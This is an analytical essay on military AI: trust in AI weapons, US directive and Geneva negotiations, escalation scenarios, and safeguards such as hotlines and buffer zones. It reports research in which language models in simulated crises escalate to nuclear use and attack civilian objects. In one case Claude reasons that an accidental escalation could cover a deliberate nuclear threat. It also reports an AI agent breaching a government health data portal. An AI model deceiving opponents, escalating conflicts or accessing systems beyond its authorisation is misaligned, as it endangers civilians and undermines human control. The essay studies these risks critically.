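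Wood compares soldiers who deploy an AI system to handlers of military dogs. A good handler can't read the dog's mind but can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Training affects how a dog does a task as well as whether it succeeds. For example, a hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch an object, but the retriever runs straight to it while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Wood wants the soldiers to take part in training the system they will deploy. They would see its data and its mistakes, try to trick it, and help with repairs and retraining after missions. In the field, they would decide when to "take off the leash" and bear responsibility for what followed.

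This proposal is practical, and parts of it would help under any theory of trust. A soldier who has watched a recogniser fail in snow knows about a weakness that an overall score of 95 per cent doesn't show. Under the proposal, a named person also has to stop an attack if the conditions look wrong. The Pentagon already requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of AI technology, but Wood points out that its policy does not explain how they should get it.

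The comparison with dogs is weakest when a handler must rely on warning signs to sense trouble. A frightened dog shows its fear, but a network may give no sign before it fails. KataGo, for example, estimated a high probability of winning games it was about to lose. Wood cites tank commanders who sense that something is wrong with their vehicle, but a misclassified truck looks like any other output on the screen.

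A handler also gets to know one dog over several years, but engineers may replace a drone's neural network every month, and the new one can have different faults. The difference Wood stresses is that networked systems can spread one mistake across many machines. He concludes that they need closer human control than animals do, but doesn't explain how one person could closely control 100 drones without radio links.

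Holding the handler responsible gives her a strong reason to be careful, but it is fair only if she could have foreseen the failure. If the network failed on a type of gravel that nobody had tested, blaming her punishes someone who could not have prevented it, while the people who chose the training images or approved the weapon escape blame. Her superiors could share the blame, but then responsibility is less clear than the comparison implies.

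Wood accepts that explanations could either help a handler who already knows the system well or dull her instincts, and says that only experiments with real teams can settle which. His own proposal needs testing too. An army could show new images to soldiers who had helped train a recogniser and to soldiers who had seen only its test scores, then compare how well each group predicted its errors. Wood also holds that using a "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable" system would be legally impermissible, however familiar its handlers were with it.

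### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. The first version, issued in 2012, aimed to minimise the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Its list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, faulty code and enemy hacking. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

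The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any type of weapon. Tests must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can understand and explain. It sets no measure of explanation and no maximum failure rate, so the approving officials decide case by case how much uncertainty is acceptable.

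This may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, so that it keeps up with AI's capabilities and with the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation.

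In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk. He credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow people to stop them. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the operators' judgement. He wrote before the new text existed, so his letter is not evidence that the new rule will be weaker. An annual review could also strengthen the directive, for example by adding requirements for retrained networks.

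### Who decides that a model is reliable enough?

Reliability was also at issue in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected to the models' reliability, not to the weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for all lawful purposes, but said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

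The two positions overlap more than they appear to, because using a weapon is unlawful if its user cannot limit its effects. The supplier and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides whether a model meets that standard. The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected governments and their commanders, unlike a software company, answer for the use of force and know the mission. But the supplier knows the model better, and the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI did not yet cover generative models. Neither side published a failure rate for a military task, so outsiders cannot tell how far the models fell short of what a weapon would need.

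### What the Red Cross and an international commission propose

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use near civilians.

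The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes further than Directive 3000.09, under which such weapons can be approved if they pass the tests and reviews. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply, because the ICRC's definition does not state how well a weapon's effects must be understood. A missile-defence network that fires only at fast, low objects over the sea would probably be allowed, while a drone that searches a city for trucks would probably be banned. For weapons between these two cases, officials would need a threshold, such as a maximum share of attacks on civilian objects in stated conditions.

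The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert group set up by the Dutch government, covers military AI more broadly in *Responsible by Design* (2025). Its non-binding advice is that states should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first design decisions and keep applying them until it leaves service, with humans responsible throughout. This approach suits learned systems better than a single review before fielding, because it gives someone a duty to act when an update changes the network.

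### The deletions in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In March 2026 the draft under discussion proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. At its final session, from 31 August to 5 September, the convention's expert group adopted a non-binding text by consensus.

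The Washington Post, citing documents and people at the UN talks, reported that American and Russian delegates struck out requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably". *WP*, a summary of the investigation in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds that they removed a duty for a human to check targets chosen by algorithms. The talks took place with the UN's cameras off and without outside observers. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) independently reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

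Neither the US State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions, so their reasons for deleting these words are unclear. Both countries publicly oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough, and both prefer national guidelines to a treaty. Washington also wanted flexibility over how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that India and Turkey took a similar position.

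This argument has some merit. Existing law already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and deleting two words from a non-binding text does not change that. Requiring predictability without agreeing how to measure it might also mean little in practice, or might stop useful defensive systems. But existing law lets each state decide what evidence it needs and keep its reviews secret. An explicit requirement would have given other states a reason to ask for test results. It is also odd for the United States to resist in Geneva a standard close to its own directive, which requires weapons to work as anticipated. The United States can rewrite that directive, which may explain why it accepts the rule for its own forces but resists one it could not change alone.

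Human Rights Watch notes that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Supporters of a predictability requirement can argue that these clauses imply one, because a commander can hardly exercise judgement over effects he cannot foresee.

### The outcome of the review conference

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference did not agree to a proposal by Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries to open treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers,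 including the United States, Russia and Israel.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group may develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The deleted words could therefore return, but only if every party accepts them, because the convention works by consensus.

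Supporters of stricter rules are numerous enough to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties backed negotiations, and in October 163 states supported a call for them in a committee of the UN General Assembly. After failing to get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through the same convention, governments negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States and Russia never joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could require predictability without the consent of the United States and Russia, but it would probably not bind them either.

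## How malfunctions can lead to escalation between states

A malfunction near a tense border can endanger people far from the weapon, because the other government may mistake it for an ordered attack and strike back. Puscas's survey of the risks of military AI includes malfunctions that lead to miscalculation and escalation. Nobody has publicly shown that a mistake by a weapon that uses machine learning started a war, so the evidence comes from other accidents, simulations and reasoning about how governments decide.

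### From a malfunction to a crisis

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, share a border, and A patrols its side with drones that attack military trucks inside a fixed strip. One night, a drone loses satellite navigation and matches the ground below it to the wrong valley. It flies 5 kilometres into B and destroys an army truck, killing nine soldiers.

By 2.30, A's headquarters has checked its orders and knows that nobody sent the drone there. It can't say why the drone went, because the explosion destroyed the records, and it doesn't know whether the 40 other drones in the air will do the same. A general in B knows that nine soldiers are dead, 40 more drones are flying, and A moved a brigade towards the border two days ago. If this is an invasion, he expects more strikes within the hour.

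State A could learn that the strike was a mistake without understanding the network, but it needs an explanation of the network's behaviour to decide whether its other drones are safe to fly and to convince State B that the strike was unintentional.

Suppose the general thinks an ordered attack and an accident are equally likely, and A telephones to say that it was an accident. An innocent government would certainly say so, but a guilty one probably would too. If the chance that a guilty government would deny the attack is 90 per cent, the probability that A ordered it is now

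(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The call barely changes the general's estimate. If A also lands all 40 drones while B watches on radar, the estimate changes much more, because an attacker would need the drones for its next strikes. If an innocent government would land them 80 per cent of the time and an attacker 10 per cent of the time, the probability that the strike was deliberate falls to about 10 per cent.

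The general's decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that A ordered the attack, L the extra loss from waiting if it did, and W the cost of striking back if it didn't. Striking back looks better if

pL > (1 − p)W

At 47 per cent, this holds even if L is only slightly larger than W. At 10 per cent, L has to be about nine times as large as W. The numbers are invented, but they show why the hour matters. With more time, B could see that no invasion followed, and A could find evidence that a guilty government could not easily produce.

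Governments can also choose to wait rather than retaliate. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. India publicly acknowledged this only two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, but its later inquiry blamed officers who had not followed procedure. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, but did not retaliate. The missile was apparently unarmed and killed nobody, so the case is a weak guide to what would happen after a malfunction that killed people. India's official explanation changed even though the accident had nothing to do with deep learning.

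### When automated systems respond to each other

In the border incident, people decide how B responds. If B's weapons responded automatically, each side's action would become the other side's input. Suppose each system answers with r times the force that it has just faced. After n responses, the force has changed by a factor of

rⁿ

If each state's weapons system answers the other with 0.8 times the force it received, ten responses shrink the exchange to about a tenth of its original size, whereas a ratio of 1.2 makes it about six times as large. Real systems would not follow such a simple rule, but neither state can find out beforehand whether an exchange would shrink or grow. Each can test its own system only against a guess at the other's secret software, so two systems that passed their tests could still escalate a conflict when they faced each other.

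Something similar happened on US financial markets in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Almost five months later, the market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reported that an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

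High-frequency traders' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Nobody had designed these programs to cause a crash. The explanation is still disputed, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

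The 2010 flash crash differs from a military escalation in an important way, because markets had agreed in advance how to stop. The futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini S&P 500 contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Hostile armies have no shared exchange that can impose a pause, and no one can undo a strike that has killed people.

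Most weapons are slower than trading programs. A drone takes minutes to reach its target and usually carries one warhead, so people have some time to intervene. The flash crash is therefore a better warning about air defence, jamming and cyber operations than about drones that patrol a border.

### Why states may field weapons early

More testing would make such malfunctions rarer, but a state may fear that its rival will field new weapons first. Suppose A and B can each test a weapon fully or field it early. A state that fields early while its rival is still testing gains an advantage worth 3, and the rival loses 3. Each early fleet also causes accidents and crises that cost both states 2. The payoffs are then:

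| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 1 |
| A fields early | A: 1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If state B tests fully, state A gets 1 by fielding early and 0 by testing fully. If B fields early, A gets −4 by fielding early and −5 by testing fully. The same holds for B, so each state does better by fielding early whatever the other does. Both end up with −4, although both would have got 0 by testing fully.

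The result depends on the cost of accidents. If each early fleet cost both states 4 instead of 2, a state that fielded early alone would get −1, compared with 0 if both tested, so both would do better to test. But officials have to estimate this cost, and they can easily underestimate it when nobody can predict a weapon's rare failures. If both states believe the cost is 2 when it is 4, both field early and each loses 8.

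Real governments have more choices than this, and a weapon that often fails may give no advantage. But the fear of losing a lead does influence policy. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, not weapons tests.

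### Language models in simulated crises

A government in a crisis may also ask a language model for advice, so researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated conflicts. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models of the time, with copies of each model playing eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

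The concern remains with newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne also built in malfunctions. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side responsible learned that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, mostly because of these settings. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one.

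A side reached all-out nuclear war three times in the games. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then escalated to all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude wrote that its own accident might give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent might see both as one planned strategy. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

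The rules encouraged some of this behaviour, because the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Time pressure also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios.

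Jensen and colleagues tested many more situations but asked for only one decision in each. They ran 9,514 prompts, based on 151 scenarios, five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

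All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 84 per cent of the time would produce five matching answers only about 42 per cent of the time, so the models were less erratic than this figure suggests. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, both of which can change the answers. Still, an officer who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would usually give that answer.

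Seemingly minor details can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a contest over an invented resource and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The risk to civilians can also grow during a crisis without any nuclear threat. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models, all of which attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A model that seems cautious in a short test might therefore become less cautious in a longer crisis.

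### War games with people

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which national-security professionals responded to the shooting down of one of their aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (2022) reports that the players generally escalated less when the aircraft was a drone than when it carried a crew.

This result is consistent with a real decision made in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

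In these cases only a drone was lost, whereas the drone in the border incident killed nine people. Restraint after each loss could also make losses more common, because governments may send drones where they would not send pilots, and may shoot down each other's drones more readily. If shootdowns became five times as frequent and each was a third as likely to escalate, the number of escalations would rise by about two-thirds.

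*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND report published in 2020, describes a war game in which experts played out a future conflict in Asia. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

Simulations cannot show how often real governments would escalate. Human players don't fear for their families, and a language model doesn't have to persuade a cabinet or face voters. Researchers also decide which options exist and what counts as winning. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Researchers also can't check the results against many real cases because, as Payne notes, no great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use. The studies are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as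 sensitivity to deadlines, that a defence ministry should test for in its own systems.

### Hotlines and notification

Rival states have long used agreements to keep accidents from turning into wars. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents that could set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024) suggests adapting such measures to AI, including ways to exchange information promptly.

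A line of communication helps only if both states use it. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Reporting a malfunction also reveals a weakness to a rival, and a state that attacked on purpose can use the same line to falsely blame its software.

The newest arrangement is the AI-incident channel between the United States and China, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the US statement uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese statement uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

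Without a definition of an incident, officials might not know when to call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that both countries would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He gives the example of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Such accidents already cross borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

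The analysts' examples mostly concern computer networks, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a drone that attacks the wrong truck. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. For a drone strike, a direct line between the two militaries may be more useful, because each knows which orders it gave and can ground its other drones.

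The leaders went further at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi in more general terms, as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

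Even Bessent's version would not have prevented the border incident, because a person launched the patrol and it was not a major military operation. The principle is better suited to preventing a government from letting software start a war than to preventing an error by one weapon.

### Limits on where autonomous weapons operate

States could also agree to keep their autonomous weapons apart. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed off-limits areas for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Suppose A and B both keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres from their border. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would take 12 minutes to reach the border. If B's radar detects it on the way, B can call A and shoot the drone down before anyone dies.

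Such a limit is easier to verify than a promise to test thoroughly, because each side can check it without seeing the other's software or test records. A run-time monitor that stops a drone at a boundary could enforce the limit, but it would fail along with the drone if it relied on the same faulty navigation. Both armies would lose the use of these weapons where they may want them most, so states already at war are unlikely to accept the limit.

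States that won't accept a buffer zone could still use a pause modelled on the trading halt. They could agree in advance that after an unexplained strike, both sides will ground the type of drone involved for an hour and let each other check by radar. A government planning further strikes with those drones would have to delay them or visibly break the agreement. The pause would leave both sides more exposed to an attack with other weapons, so it would have to be short.
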